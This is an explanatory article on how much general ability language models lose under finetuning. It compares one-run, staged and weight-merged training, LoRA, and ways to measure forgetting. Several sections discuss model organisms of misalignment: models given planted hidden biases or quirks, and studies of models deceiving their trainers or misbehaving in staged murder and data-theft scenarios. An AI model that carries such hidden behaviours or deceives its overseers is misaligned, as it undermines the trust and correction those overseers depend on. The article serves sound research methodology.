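# How much general ability finetuning costs: one-run, staged and weight-space training compared

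## What finetuning changes in a model and three ways to install a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its weights, billions of numbers arranged in large matrices, store everything it has learned. Pretraining sets these weights by having the model predict enormous amounts of general text, which produces a base model. Further training in following instructions and holding a conversation turns a base model into a chat model, the kind most people talk to. Finetuning is any training that starts from already trained weights, and it usually takes far less data than pretraining.

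People finetune a model to give it a behaviour it lacked. A company may want its customer-service assistant always to introduce itself under the company's name, and a researcher may plant a hidden bias to see whether a colleague can find it. The same training can make the model worse at mathematics, science questions or following instructions, even when no training example involved them. Capability damage is this loss of general ability on tasks unrelated to the installed behaviour. The amount of damage may depend on whether developers install the behaviour in one training run, in several runs one after another, or by adding together separately trained weight changes.

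### Supervised finetuning and full finetuning

In supervised finetuning (SFT) the training data are pairs, each a prompt x and the answer y that the model should learn to give. The model assigns a probability to every token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, and training raises those probabilities. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

maximise over Φ: Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P_Φ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

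where Φ stands for all the weights, the outer sum runs over the training pairs and the inner one over the tokens of each answer. The computer works out, for a small batch of examples, how a slight change in each weight would affect this sum. It then moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases it, and goes on to the next batch. The learning rate sets the length of the step.

Full finetuning can change every weight in the model. It updates the weights from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has one number for each weight, or 175 billion for GPT-3.

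The finetuning objective covers only the answers in the training set, so it does not reward the model for keeping other abilities, such as solving equations. The weights that produce the new behaviour also contribute to those abilities, so a training step that makes the behaviour more likely can disturb them. Nothing in the training counteracts this unless the trainer mixes in ordinary examples, a practice called replay.

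### Catastrophic forgetting

The general problem is much older than language models. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trace the term "catastrophic forgetting" to work on neural networks by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and French in 1999, and use it for extreme forgetting. The usual explanation, which *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives, is that training on new data can overwrite weights that earlier tasks depended on.

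Overwriting may not fully explain why language models perform worse after finetuning, because an ability can remain in the weights without the model using it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies that suggest this. Kotha and colleagues (2024) concluded that finetuning skews a model's implicit inference about which task it faces rather than erasing the ability. Jiang and colleagues (2024) attributed the declines they saw mainly to lost instruction following. A model that ignores the required answer format can fail a mathematics test as badly as one that has lost its mathematical ability, though it may be much easier to repair. Estimates of the decline also vary, from about 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, in one of the listed studies to about 10% in another.

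### Why the loss matters

When finetuning lowers the general ability of a model in a product, users get a model that is worse at everything else they ask of it. Developers also use SFT to make models safer. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) points out that this alignment training has the same aim as much other finetuning, which is to teach a behaviour while preserving capability.

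The damage also harms research on model organisms, though less obviously. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given an unusual or undesired behaviour in order to study it. The term comes from biology, and in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic compared the work to creating an example of a disease in laboratory mice. Hubinger and three co-authors had argued in a 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that researchers in the field had almost no strong empirical evidence about the failures they feared most, such as a model deceiving its trainers. Constructed examples, they argued, would let researchers learn what causes such failures and which remedies work.

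Researchers also use model organisms to test interpretability methods, which try to infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Because the researchers know what behaviour they planted, they can check whether a method finds it. For example, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, then set an investigating agent to discover the bias. Such a test is informative only if the organism resembles the models that the method is meant for. Wang and colleagues describe two organisms that both show their planted behaviour about 71% of the time. One of them lapses into repetition in ordinary conversation, and a common interpretability tool found traces of the planted behaviour less often in that one. Testing the tool on the damaged organism alone would have made it look weaker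 than it is. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, likewise found that the training method strongly affects what interpretability tools recover.

How much the damage matters depends on what the model organism is for. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes a range of uses, the least demanding of which is to prove that a behaviour is possible. Some damage is tolerable for that purpose. In *your model organisms might be fried*, a team at Arcadia Alignment reported widespread damage. One commenter on the post said that such defects are a real problem for organisms used to test auditing methods, but not for several other kinds of study.

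### LoRA: training a small addition to frozen weights

Full finetuning of a large model needs a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced, leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *LoRA Without Regret*, writes the resulting matrix as

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The trained pair, B and A, is a LoRA adapter.

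The number r, called the rank, limits how varied the change can be. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each built from one column of B and one row of A. Each piece adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by how strongly one particular direction is present in the input. A rank-16 adapter can add sixteen such vectors.

The factor α/r scales the whole product. With α = 32, the value Thinking Machines used, it is 2 at rank 16 and one half at rank 64. Dividing by r keeps early training almost the same at every rank, so the best learning rate hardly depends on the rank. Raising α has much the same effect as raising the learning rate, according to Hu and colleagues, at least with the common optimiser Adam and a suitable initial scale. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product is zero and the first step starts from exactly the original model.

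In a model with seven billion weights, a typical matrix is 4096 by 4096 and holds 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA freezes this matrix and trains B and A instead. At rank 16, B and A hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is about 0.8% of the number in the frozen matrix. The count grows in proportion to the rank, and at rank 256 it reaches an eighth of the matrix.

Adding BA can change every entry of W, because BA is also a 4096 by 4096 matrix, but its low rank restricts the pattern of those changes. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA preserved more of the base model's other abilities than full finetuning did, but learned less well in their standard low-rank settings. LoRA adapters vary widely in size. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, while later practice is to adapt all the large matrices in each layer. By Thinking Machines' count, adapters on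 all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, have about 3 million trained numbers at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256.

After training, one can compute W′ and store it in place of W, which leaves an ordinary model that runs at normal speed. LoRA and full finetuning are thus two ways to change the weights, and each of the three routes can use either.

### The three routes in symbols

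W now stands for all the weights of the starting model, the checkpoint where the installation begins, and D stands for a change to them, with one number per weight. With LoRA, D is (α/r)BA for each adapted matrix and zero elsewhere.

The one-run route trains once on all the data and goes from W to W + D. In the staged route, a run on one dataset leads from W to W + D₁. A further run on other data starts from those weights and ends at W + D₁ + D₂. The weight-space route trains D₁ and D₂ in separate runs that both start from W, and then forms

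W + aD₁ + bD₂

by plain addition, with no training afterwards. The coefficients a and b set how much of each change goes in.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector as a model's weights after finetuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding the vector to the original weights reproduces the finetuned model, and adding half of it gives weights halfway between the original and the finetuned ones. Multiplying the vector by a negative coefficient before adding it moves the model away from the behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient by trying values on held-out data, which takes little compute because each trial needs only an addition and a test.

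The sum of two adapters must be taken over their products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, separately for each weight matrix, as in the notation of *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Adding the B matrices and the A matrices first and then multiplying gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂). This contains the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither training run produced.

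*Merge to Learn* (Morrison, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares the three routes, using its own names for them. In that paper, W is a pretrained model, D₁ comes from general instruction training, and D₂ comes from data for a new skill such as coding.

| Route | Final weights | Where the training of D₂ starts | Name in Morrison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | W + D | there is no separate D₂ | retraining |
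| Staged | W + D₁ + D₂ | W + D₁ | continued finetuning |
| Weight-space | W + aD₁ + bD₂ | W | parallel train then merge |

Trainers often can't add a skill in one run, because that requires training on all the general instruction data again together with the new data, and the developers of many open models, including Llama 3, never released their instruction data. The other two routes need only the new examples and a suitable set of published weights.

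### Why the second change is different

The staged and weight-space formulas are written the same way when a = b = 1, but D₂ stands for a different quantity in each, even if the dataset, learning rate and number of steps are the same.

L₂ is the loss on the second dataset, which training is meant to reduce, and η is the learning rate. In the simplest kind of training, the first step of a separate run is −η∇L₂(W), a short move down the slope of L₂ at the starting model. A staged run starts from a model that already contains D₁, so its first step is −η∇L₂(W + D₁). For small D₁, the two steps differ by about −ηH₂D₁, where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of L₂. This matrix describes how the slope for one weight changes when another weight moves. The steps are the same only if D₁ leaves the slope of L₂ unchanged, and after the first step the two runs continue from different places.

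A model with a single weight, starting at 0, illustrates how the methods can differ. Suppose the loss on the first dataset is lowest when the weight is 3, and the loss on the second is lowest when it is 4. Staged training moves the weight to 3 and then to 4, so D₁ = 3 and D₂ = 1. The model then fits the second dataset as well as it can but has forgotten some of the first, which it now fits less well. Separate runs give D₁ = 3 and D₂ = 4. Adding these changes puts the weight at 7, too far for either dataset, while a = b = ½ puts it at 3.5. One run on both datasets with equal weight and a squared-error loss also ends at 3.5.

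Real networks have billions of weights and can often fit both datasets at once, so the toy case exaggerates the conflict. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors from image models were mostly close to perpendicular, with the largest overlaps between similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, so the risk of overshooting should be greatest where two datasets teach partly the same thing. Even so, staged training on D₂ can correct for or undo the effects of D₁, while separate training on D₂ does neither. Adding the two separately trained changes also gives weights that no training run has produced.

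Morrison and colleagues write τ_D for the change that the new data cause in the pretrained model, and τ_CFT for the change that the same data cause in the instruction-trained model. Adding τ_CFT to the instruction-trained model in full gives the same result as staged training. Adding it with a coefficient below 1 gives a weakened second stage, which is a mixture of the staged and weight-space routes. Wang and colleagues do something similar after a single run, moving the finished organism part of the way back towards its starting model. For a LoRA adapter, this amounts to multiplying α by a number between 0 and 1.

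### The name of a route depends on the starting point

Whether training counts as one-run or staged depends on which model is taken as the starting point. Suppose a researcher downloads a chat model and trains it once on examples of a behaviour. This is one-run training if the starting point is the chat model. But the developer made the chat model by instruction-training a base model, so the researcher's run is a further stage if the starting point is the base model. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different comparisons. The one-run alternative to a second stage would be to train the base model on the instruction data and the behaviour data together.

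The measured damage also depends on which earlier model the final model is compared with. If instruction training raised a model's score on some test from 40 to 60 and the behaviour training then lowered it to 50, the final model scores ten points below the chat model but ten points above the base model.

Researchers use the term "base model" inconsistently. Biderman and colleagues use it for a Llama 2 model that has only been pretrained. Wang and colleagues use it for whatever model an organism started from, which in one of their main comparisons is gemma-2-2b-it, a model Google had already trained to follow instructions. A loss "relative to the base model" is therefore measured against a pretrained model in the first paper, but against a chat model in that comparison.

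## Setting up a fair comparison between routes

To compare routes fairly, a researcher has to hold everything else as equal as possible. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the starting model, the training data and the behaviour test. If one route gets replay examples and another does not, any difference in damage may come from the replay.
2. Tune each route separately, with about the same number of trial runs for each.
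3. Save several models per route. For the one-run and staged routes these are checkpoints from different points in training. For the weight-space route they are sums with different coefficients a and b.
4. Measure the behaviour strength and general ability of every saved model, then compare ability between models of equal strength.
5. Repeat with several random seeds, which set the order of the data and the random numbers in a new adapter.

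The behaviour test is a fixed set of prompts on which the behaviour should appear, with a rule for deciding whether an answer shows it. Behaviour strength is the share of answers that show the behaviour. None of these prompts should occur in training, and it is best to have two sets, one for choosing checkpoints and another for reporting results. The choice of ability benchmarks and the size of their error bars matter just as much, and a later section covers them.

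### The trade-off curve

As *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) points out, the surest way to forget nothing is to leave the model unchanged. Learning as much as possible means changing more weights, at a higher learning rate, for more steps. A researcher can plot this trade-off with one point for each saved model, putting behaviour strength on the horizontal axis and retained ability on the vertical axis. The starting model sits at the top left, and training moves it right and usually down. The trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, joins the points that no other model from the same route beats on both measures. At any behaviour strength, the route with the higher curve does less damage to general ability.

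A route that has barely taught the model the behaviour also sits near the top left. The model may have lost little ability only because it learned so little, and a table that lists only the loss would make the route seem to do little damage.

Choosing a single learning rate for each method has already misled comparisons of LoRA with full finetuning. Biderman and colleagues, who found that LoRA learns less and forgets less, used only the learning rate that taught the new task best for each method. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems in a similar setting and got the same result when they chose learning rates that way. But when they plotted every learning rate they had tried, along with checkpoints from partway through each run, they could find a fully finetuned checkpoint to compare with any LoRA one that had learned at least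 as much as the LoRA checkpoint and forgotten less. This held when full finetuning used the same optimiser as pretraining, and other optimisers did worse.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a starting model scores 70 on a test of general ability and shows the desired behaviour in 2% of answers. One team trains the behaviour in a single run and stops when it appears in 95% of answers, with the ability score at 64. Another team uses two stages and stops at 60%, with the score at 67. The staged route seems to have lowered the score by three points and the one-run route by six.

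Both teams then go back to their saved checkpoints, and the second team also trains for longer. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Behaviour strength | Ability, one run | Ability, staged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (starting model) | 70 | 70 |
| 40% | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| 60% | 69 | 67 |
| 80% | 67.5 | 63.5 |
| 95% | 64 | not reached |

At a strength of 60%, the one-run route has lost one point of general ability and the staged route three, so the ranking has reversed. At 80%, the losses are 2.5 and 6.5 points. The staged route had appeared to lose less only because its team stopped earlier.

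Checkpoints from different routes rarely have exactly the same strength, but linear interpolation between neighbouring checkpoints usually estimates ability well enough. For the one-run route at 70% strength, it gives an ability of 68.25. Interpolation fails near 100%, because many checkpoints have the same strength while their ability keeps falling, so it is better to compare the routes at a lower strength.

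Real curves can also cross or separate suddenly, and a comparison at one strength would miss this. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fixed the permitted loss of ability and measured how much SFT and self-distillation could each teach within it. In self-distillation, the model trains on answers it generates itself, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. On questions from the American bar exam, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation 8.6 when the model could lose at most two points of ability. When the limit rose to three points, SFT still gained 7.3 but self-distillation gained 18.5. The methods would have looked nearly equal if tested only at the two-point limit.

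Joshi and colleagues mainly ranked settings by a simpler measure, the gain on the new task plus the change in general ability. For installing a behaviour, the drawback of this sum is that models that differ greatly in both strength and damage can get the same total. A model that gains 10 points and loses 1 scores the same as one that gains 20 and loses 11.

### Tuning each route

A learning rate that suits one route may be too high or too low for another. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six kinds of adapter, both with a learning rate chosen for each and with one rate shared by all. With separately chosen rates, LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. With the shared rate, a LoRA variant called PiSSA forgot the most in all 39 complete comparisons on mathematics and coding. The shared-rate result is useful to someone who wants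 to swap one adapter for another in an existing recipe, but it doesn't establish which method forgets less when each has a suitable learning rate.

Choosing settings by their score on the new task alone is not enough either. When Joshi and colleagues used SFT to train a model to choose software tools, the setting that scored 1.03 points higher on the new task retained 9.27 points less of the model's other abilities. How much damage a route appears to do can therefore depend on a nearly arbitrary choice between settings, which is another reason to plot them all.

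The number of trials matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly lucky. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, give a bound on this luck. If a researcher tries K candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score exceeds the candidate's true average by at most

s√(2 ln K)

in expectation, where s is the size of the random error in one score. Their planning benchmark runs from 0 to 1 and has an error of 0.023, so 10 to 30 candidates allow an inflation of up to 0.05 or 0.06. Averaging four runs of the test halves it. A route with more trial runs gets more of this luck, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their search favoured self-distillation, which had twice as many candidates as SFT. Scoring the chosen model again on fresh questions removes the inflation. They did this for every test except the tool-use one, which had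 only 97 questions, too few to split.

### Equal strength does not make two models alike

Szablewski and colleagues took unusual care over matching in their "model organism lottery" study. They trained 61 models, based on two architectures of about a billion weights each, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any military discussion. Six of their seven training methods were applied to a finished chat model, using example conversations, documents that convey the quirk indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh added the quirk during the original model's own training on answer pairs.

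For each quirk, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed it about equally often. On separate test prompts, nearly all the models showed the quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the reference model's. The models also had to avoid showing it in unrelated conversations, where it appeared in 0.14% of answers on average and never in more than 1%. The researchers dropped one group of submarine models from the main results because another language model could often guess the quirk from their ordinary answers.

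The matched models still gave very different interpretability results. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models, but in only 16.3% on models that had learned the same quirk by imitating one of them. The ranking of training methods also differed between quirks and between the two architectures. Changing the source of the training data changed the results too, even with the quirk, method and strength held constant.

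Random variation in training probably does not explain this. When Szablewski and colleagues reshuffled the training data twice for the cake quirk, the scores barely changed. But that quirk was hard to detect in almost every model, so the scores had little room to vary, and they lacked the resources to repeat the test on other quirks.

Behaviour strength is one number from one set of prompts, and different changes to the weights can produce the same number. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in behaviour remained after matching and that a richer set of behavioural checks might account for more of the gap. Their study is about interpretability and does not rank methods by capability damage. Models matched on behaviour strength can therefore be compared on how much ability they lost to reach it, but they may differ in other ways.

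The behaviour test needs prompts that should not trigger the behaviour as well as prompts that should. In *your model organisms might be fried*, the Arcadia team examined 18,584 completions from model organisms trained on documents about a fictional AI system. About 15% mentioned the system or its fictional maker, often in reply to prompts that had nothing to do with AI. A test that used only prompts meant to trigger the behaviour would not detect those unrelated mentions.

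### Measuring all the models in one session

The same model can score differently on different days. De la Fuente and Conmy measured how often models misbehaved in two staged scenarios, one about murder and one about data theft. In one comparison, two models seemed to differ by 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap shrank to 0.002 when the researchers measured both together. Tian and colleagues saw one unchanged configuration's score drift by up to 0.05 between nights, and they treated differences below 0.035 as noise even within a single night.

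De la Fuente and Conmy's gap was in the behaviour measure, not in general ability. Such an error still harms a comparison of routes, because it shifts a model sideways on the trade-off plot, where it is then compared with the wrong model. De la Fuente and Conmy now test the models they want to compare in one session where they can. Otherwise, they retest the starting model in each batch and combine batches only if its score agrees with its earlier ones.

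The grader also has to stay the same. De la Fuente and Conmy found that an earlier grading model had overcounted murder by a factor of about two, and by more for some models than for others. Because the error differs between models, subtracting one model's score from another's does not cancel it out.

### Rounding when an adapter is folded into the weights

Folding a LoRA adapter into the frozen weights means storing their sum, often in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Adding 0.00005 to a weight of that size changes nothing because the sum rounds back to the old value, while adding 0.00007 raises it by the full 0.00012. An update made of many tiny changes can therefore largely disappear. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), which deals with deliberately small updates, reports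 that folding removed about two thirds of the update's norm, a measure of its overall size, and that smaller updates lost a larger share.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether this matters in practice in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They had trained two chat models, with 2 and 8 billion weights, to resist misleading hints about the answer to a question. Only 3 of 51 checkpoints met the criteria they had set before looking at any results, which were that the folded model give the same answer as the unfolded one on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and that three summary rates each change by no more than 0.02.

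The rule was strict, and most summary rates moved very little. The largest changes came from a method whose updates were small and spread out. On the smaller model, folding made that method's checkpoints follow unfamiliar kinds of misleading hint 5.9 percentage points more often, which undid part of the training. Gupta and colleagues repeated nearly all their evaluations with unfolded adapters, which changed two of their ten learning rate choices.

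Rounding can bias a comparison of routes, because the weight-space route normally adds its changes to the model's weights and rounds the result, while a one-run adapter can stay separate. If folding changes into the weights weakens both the trained behaviour and the damage to general ability, the finetuning will look less harmful than it should. The simplest precaution is to test every model in the form people will use, and to compare any folded adapter with its unfolded version. If a route requires several additions, it helps to do them at higher precision and round once at the end.

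### A control adapter

Some of the loss in general ability may come from finetuning itself, regardless of the training data. To estimate how much, a researcher can train a control adapter of the same size, for the same number of steps, on data that do not contain the behaviour. If the control loses as much ability as the real adapter, the behaviour did not cause the loss.

The choice of control data affects how much general ability finetuning appears to remove. Tian and colleagues trained adapters on records of successful planning, which raised scores on new tasks by 0.13. A control trained on the same kind of records with the answers shuffled scored 0.16 to 0.23 below the untrained model. This contrast is good evidence that the gain came from the content of the records. But the control's drop would be a poor estimate of the ordinary loss from finetuning, because shuffled answers teach the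 model to be wrong. Training on sensible answers to unrelated prompts gives a fairer baseline for measuring that loss.

A control can also change the behaviour. For one of their methods, Gupta and colleagues trained a control on the same questions and answers with the misleading hints removed. On the smaller model, the control produced two thirds of the method's reduction in how often the model followed the kind of hint used in training. Much of the method's apparent success therefore came from finetuning the model on its own answers. On the larger model, the same control made the model follow hints more often, so a control result from one starting model may not hold for another.

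## Measuring the general ability a model has lost

The vertical axis of a trade-off curve shows a score for general ability. Researchers usually get this score by running the starting model and the finetuned model on the same public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Five common benchmarks test quite different skills.

| Test | Material | What the model must produce | Score from guessing |
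|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 school and university subjects | one letter | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level | one letter, usually after long reasoning | 25% |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems | a worked solution with a final answer | near 0 |
| IFEval | about 540 prompts with instructions a program can check, such as a ban on commas | a text that obeys the instructions | depends on the instruction |
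| HumanEval | 164 short programming tasks | a Python function that passes hidden tests | near 0 |

In 2024 the developers of the open model Tülu 3 used MMLU to test knowledge, MATH to test mathematics, HumanEval to test coding and IFEval to test instruction following, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*. Similar tests still serve as a quick check for damage. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that search for finetuning methods to fix alignment failures. Anthropic rejects any method that significantly lowers a model's score on MMLU, IFEval or GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics word problems.

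### Short answers and long reasoning

RLHF Book says that in the current version of MMLU, the model gives only the letter of its answer, which is one token. A reasoning model may need thousands of tokens to answer a hard GPQA question, and an error at any point can make the final answer wrong.

Suppose finetuning leaves a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance, at each token, of getting stuck repeating itself or making a mistake it never corrects. This would almost never affect a one-letter answer, but the chance of completing a 5,000-token solution without such a failure would be 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. These numbers are invented, and real models often correct their own mistakes, so the effect of length is probably weaker in practice.

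De la Fuente and Conmy found damage on GPQA Diamond that did not show up on MMLU. They trained a small reasoning model on two versions of the same material that differed in who had written the reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored at least about seven points lower after training on one version than on the other, and the gap persisted across training seeds. They found no clear difference on 400 MMLU questions. With that many questions the standard error is about two points, so they could have missed a small gap but probably not one of seven points.

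Answer length cannot be the whole explanation, because the losses were more similar across adapters on 400 MATH problems, which also need long working. GPQA questions are also harder than most MMLU questions and cover fewer subjects. An evaluation should therefore include at least one hard test with long answers and let the model reason as it will in actual use.

### Drop, relative drop and retention

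If a₀ is the starting model's score and a₁ the finetuned model's score on the same test, there are three common ways to express the loss:

- absolute drop = a₀ − a₁, in percentage points
- relative drop = (a₀ − a₁)/a₀
- retention = a₁/a₀, which is 1 minus the relative drop

If a score falls from 70% to 63%, the absolute drop is 7 points, the relative drop is 10% and retention is 90%. A fall from 20% to 13% is also 7 points, but the relative drop is 35%. Retention exceeds 100% when the score rises.

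Relative figures make tests with different scales easier to compare, but they exaggerate noise where the starting score is low. They also understate the loss on multiple-choice tests. A model that falls from 30% to 25% on four-option questions has a retention of 83%, even though it now does no better than guessing. Subtracting the guessing score c from both scores gives an adjusted retention, (a₁ − c)/(a₀ − c), which is zero in this case. For the fall from 70% to 63%, the adjusted retention is 38/45, or 84%.

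### Counting the questions gained and lost

All of these measures start from an average, which can stay the same while a model changes a great deal. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* argues that gains in knowledge do not cancel out losses, because learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another. The paper therefore compares the model's answers before and after training, question by question. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards. The share that went from wrong to right is called backward transfer.

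In this invented example, a model answers 100 four-option questions before and after finetuning.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The score is 70% both times, so the absolute drop is zero, but the model now fails 12 questions it used to answer correctly.

Some of those 12 may have been lucky guesses. To correct for luck, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. Random picks fail k − 1 times for every success. A model that gets a share 1 − a₀ of the questions wrong has therefore got about (1 − a₀)/(k − 1) right by luck, which is 10 questions here. Multiplying by the share wrong after training gives the forgetting to expect from chance:

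F_chance = (1 − a₀)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₁)

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, which leaves a corrected forgetting of 9%. The corrected gain is also 9%. By the same reasoning, the model truly knew only 60 of the 70 answers it got right, so it lost 9 of 60. (For a fall from 80% to 70% in which no question improves, the formula gives 8%, although the paper's text has "about 6%".)

The correction can be too small. It assumes that questions the model guessed before training are no more likely than others to be wrong afterwards, but the model will often still be guessing on those questions. Suppose training changed nothing, and the model answers the same 60 questions correctly both times and makes new guesses on the other 40, each with a ¼ chance of being right. On average, 40 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5 questions will go from right to wrong. The formula removes 3 of them and counts the other 4.5 as forgetting.

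Harmon and colleagues checked their results by counting only questions on which two runs of the same model agreed. This removes many lucky guesses, and the results correlated closely with those from the formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses another safeguard, a null test that compares two samples from one unchanged model. Here, that would mean running the starting model twice and counting how many answers change. The forgetting measured in the finetuned model should exceed that number.

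In practice, gains can offset losses and leave the average nearly flat. When instruction training turned the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model into a chat model, its answers went from right to wrong on 5.3% of the questions in history, law and other liberal arts subjects, and from wrong to right on 5.6%, after correction.

### What the question-by-question study found

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of published models, each a finetuned model and the model it came from. They took questions from nearly 100 subsets of public benchmarks, ran each test at least three times and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. They classed forgetting below 10% as low, from 10% to 20% as moderate and above 20% as high.

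The table gives some of their overall results, as percentages of all questions, with the correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Instruction training | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
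| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | OpenThinker 7B | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Large-scale training on mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Most of the training they examined caused low to moderate forgetting, less than they had expected from earlier research on sequential training. Models trained on narrow data, such as just mathematics or code, usually lost more than those trained on a mixture. Training on small amounts of data did little harm, but with large amounts the losses ranged from 1.3% to 28.8%, and no single factor explained the variation. Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, caused similar amounts of forgetting.

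The losses were often largest in a group of questions labelled "culture", where Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% during instruction training. That group contains only two tasks, on sports and film recommendations, so it covers little of culture in general.

Averaging a finetuned model's weights with those of its starting model did not reliably restore lost knowledge. It slightly improved OpenThinker, whose task vector had only 1.8% of the norm of the original weights. OpenThinker3's task vector had about 20% of the norm, and its averaged version often repeated words or phrases without ever giving an answer.

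These comparisons are observational. The models in a pair can differ in data, size and training method, so comparing them can show how much changed but not which choice caused it. Developers also tend to test models before they publish them, so the sample probably leaves out many failed runs. Losses may be higher when a researcher finetunes a chat model on a few thousand examples of one odd behaviour.

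### A wider list of abilities

Even a careful count of questions shows damage only in the abilities those questions test. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measures more broadly, using about 19,300 test items from 28 existing benchmarks, and sorts what it measures into three groups.

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do when prompted well | knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, truthfulness, and robustness to rewording, unfamiliar material and other languages |
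| WILL: what the model does by default | willingness to answer, how much relevant information it includes, length and formatting |
| HOW: how reliably it carries out a request | instruction following, output format, tool use, consistency over several turns, long documents, citations |

In one of their examples, they trained a Qwen 3 model with 80 billion weights on legal material. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval. Someone who ran only those two tests would have concluded that the training did no harm. But the model's multilingual robustness, which they measured with mathematics problems and other tasks in several languages, fell by 16.4%. These are relative changes, so a model that started at 80% on the multilingual tests would lose about 13 points.

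Thede and colleagues trained seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion weights on legal or medical data. They compared SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. With data and settings matched, performance across all their measures fell by an average of 12.7% after SFT and 2.7% after DPO. The losses depended heavily on the model family. After SFT on legal data, Llama models lost up to 29.4% in multilingual robustness, while Gemma models were largely unaffected there. Instead, the Gemma models' willingness to attempt underspecified requests fell by 54.9%. Larger models did not consistently lose less.

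The averages include measures that not everyone would call ability. After SFT, Gemma's answers became 39.3% less verbose, which counts as severe forgetting on this scale, but a company might have wanted shorter answers. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs rather than harm. The CAN and HOW groups are the relevant measures of capability damage in the sense used here. It is better to report the WILL group separately, especially when the installed behaviour is itself a change of default, such as brevity.

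### Wrong answers and missing answers

Finetuning can lower a model's benchmark score by causing wrong answers or by causing answers that the marking program cannot find, which usually get no credit either. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code put the right answer inside a program, and others replied with a number when the test required the letter beside it. As a check, they had a language model extract the answers, which made some results less extreme but left the overall trends unchanged.

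In their GPQA analysis, de la Fuente and Conmy measured how often a model gave any readable answer. Before training, Qwen3-32B gave one for about 98% of the questions and scored about 70%. After full finetuning on answers from another company's model, it gave one for only about 71% and scored 50.5%.

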